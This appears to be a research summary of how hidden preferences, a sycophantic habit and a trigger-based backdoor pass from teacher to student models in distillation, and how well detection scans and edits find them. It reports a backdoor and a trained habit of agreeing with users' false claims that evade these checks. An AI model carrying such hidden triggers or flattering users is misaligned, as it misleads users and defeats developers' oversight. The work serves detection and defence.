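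A preference for a single word is easy to find after training, even if it was hidden in the training data. Madl's scan compares the student's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts with those of students from ordinary teachers, and flags the word whose probability has gained the most. A student with a hidden preference scored higher than one without in 99.9% of comparisons for Pythia and 99.6% for Qwen. The favoured word ranked in the top five for all 32 students in the main test.

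With a threshold set using 30 clean students, the scan raised a false alarm for 6.7% of clean models. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 students had a hidden preference, the scan would also flag about 66 of the other 990. Once the scan finds the word, a small edit to that word's output vector can remove the preference. In Pythia, this edit reduced the word's probability from about 50% to less than 0.1%, with no measurable effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text.

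The scan is much less useful for behaviour that no single word expresses. Madl trained a Gemma teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true, and removed words such as "yes", "no" and "wrong" from the student's loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency. The scan detected something unusual, but editing the words it flagged did not change the behaviour.

The habit can still be detected: Madl measured it by making false claims to the student, and any developer who thought to do the same would find it. The distillation questions contained users' claims, so the habit did not pass through unrelated data.

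A test for the right trait can still miss it if the context is wrong. Without the system prompt used in training, Vo and colleagues' students did not mention their preference for owls, but they kept an internal trace of it. Egan and colleagues' students trained on written-out reasoning rarely showed their animal preference when asked ordinary questions, but did so more often when asked to reason first. Tests should therefore include both the system prompt and the formats used in training.

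A deliberate backdoor is harder still to detect, because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Madl trained students to refuse requests marked "restricted" unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, using only harmless requests. He then searched for a soft prompt that would make the students comply without the trigger, expecting the backdoor to make this easier. It was harder with the backdoored Gemma student than with clean models, and the backdoored Qwen student fell within the normal range. Other searches might succeed, but a developer who relied on this one would have judged the Gemma student safer than a clean model. Madl concludes that controlling the teacher and the training process is the best protection against such behaviour.
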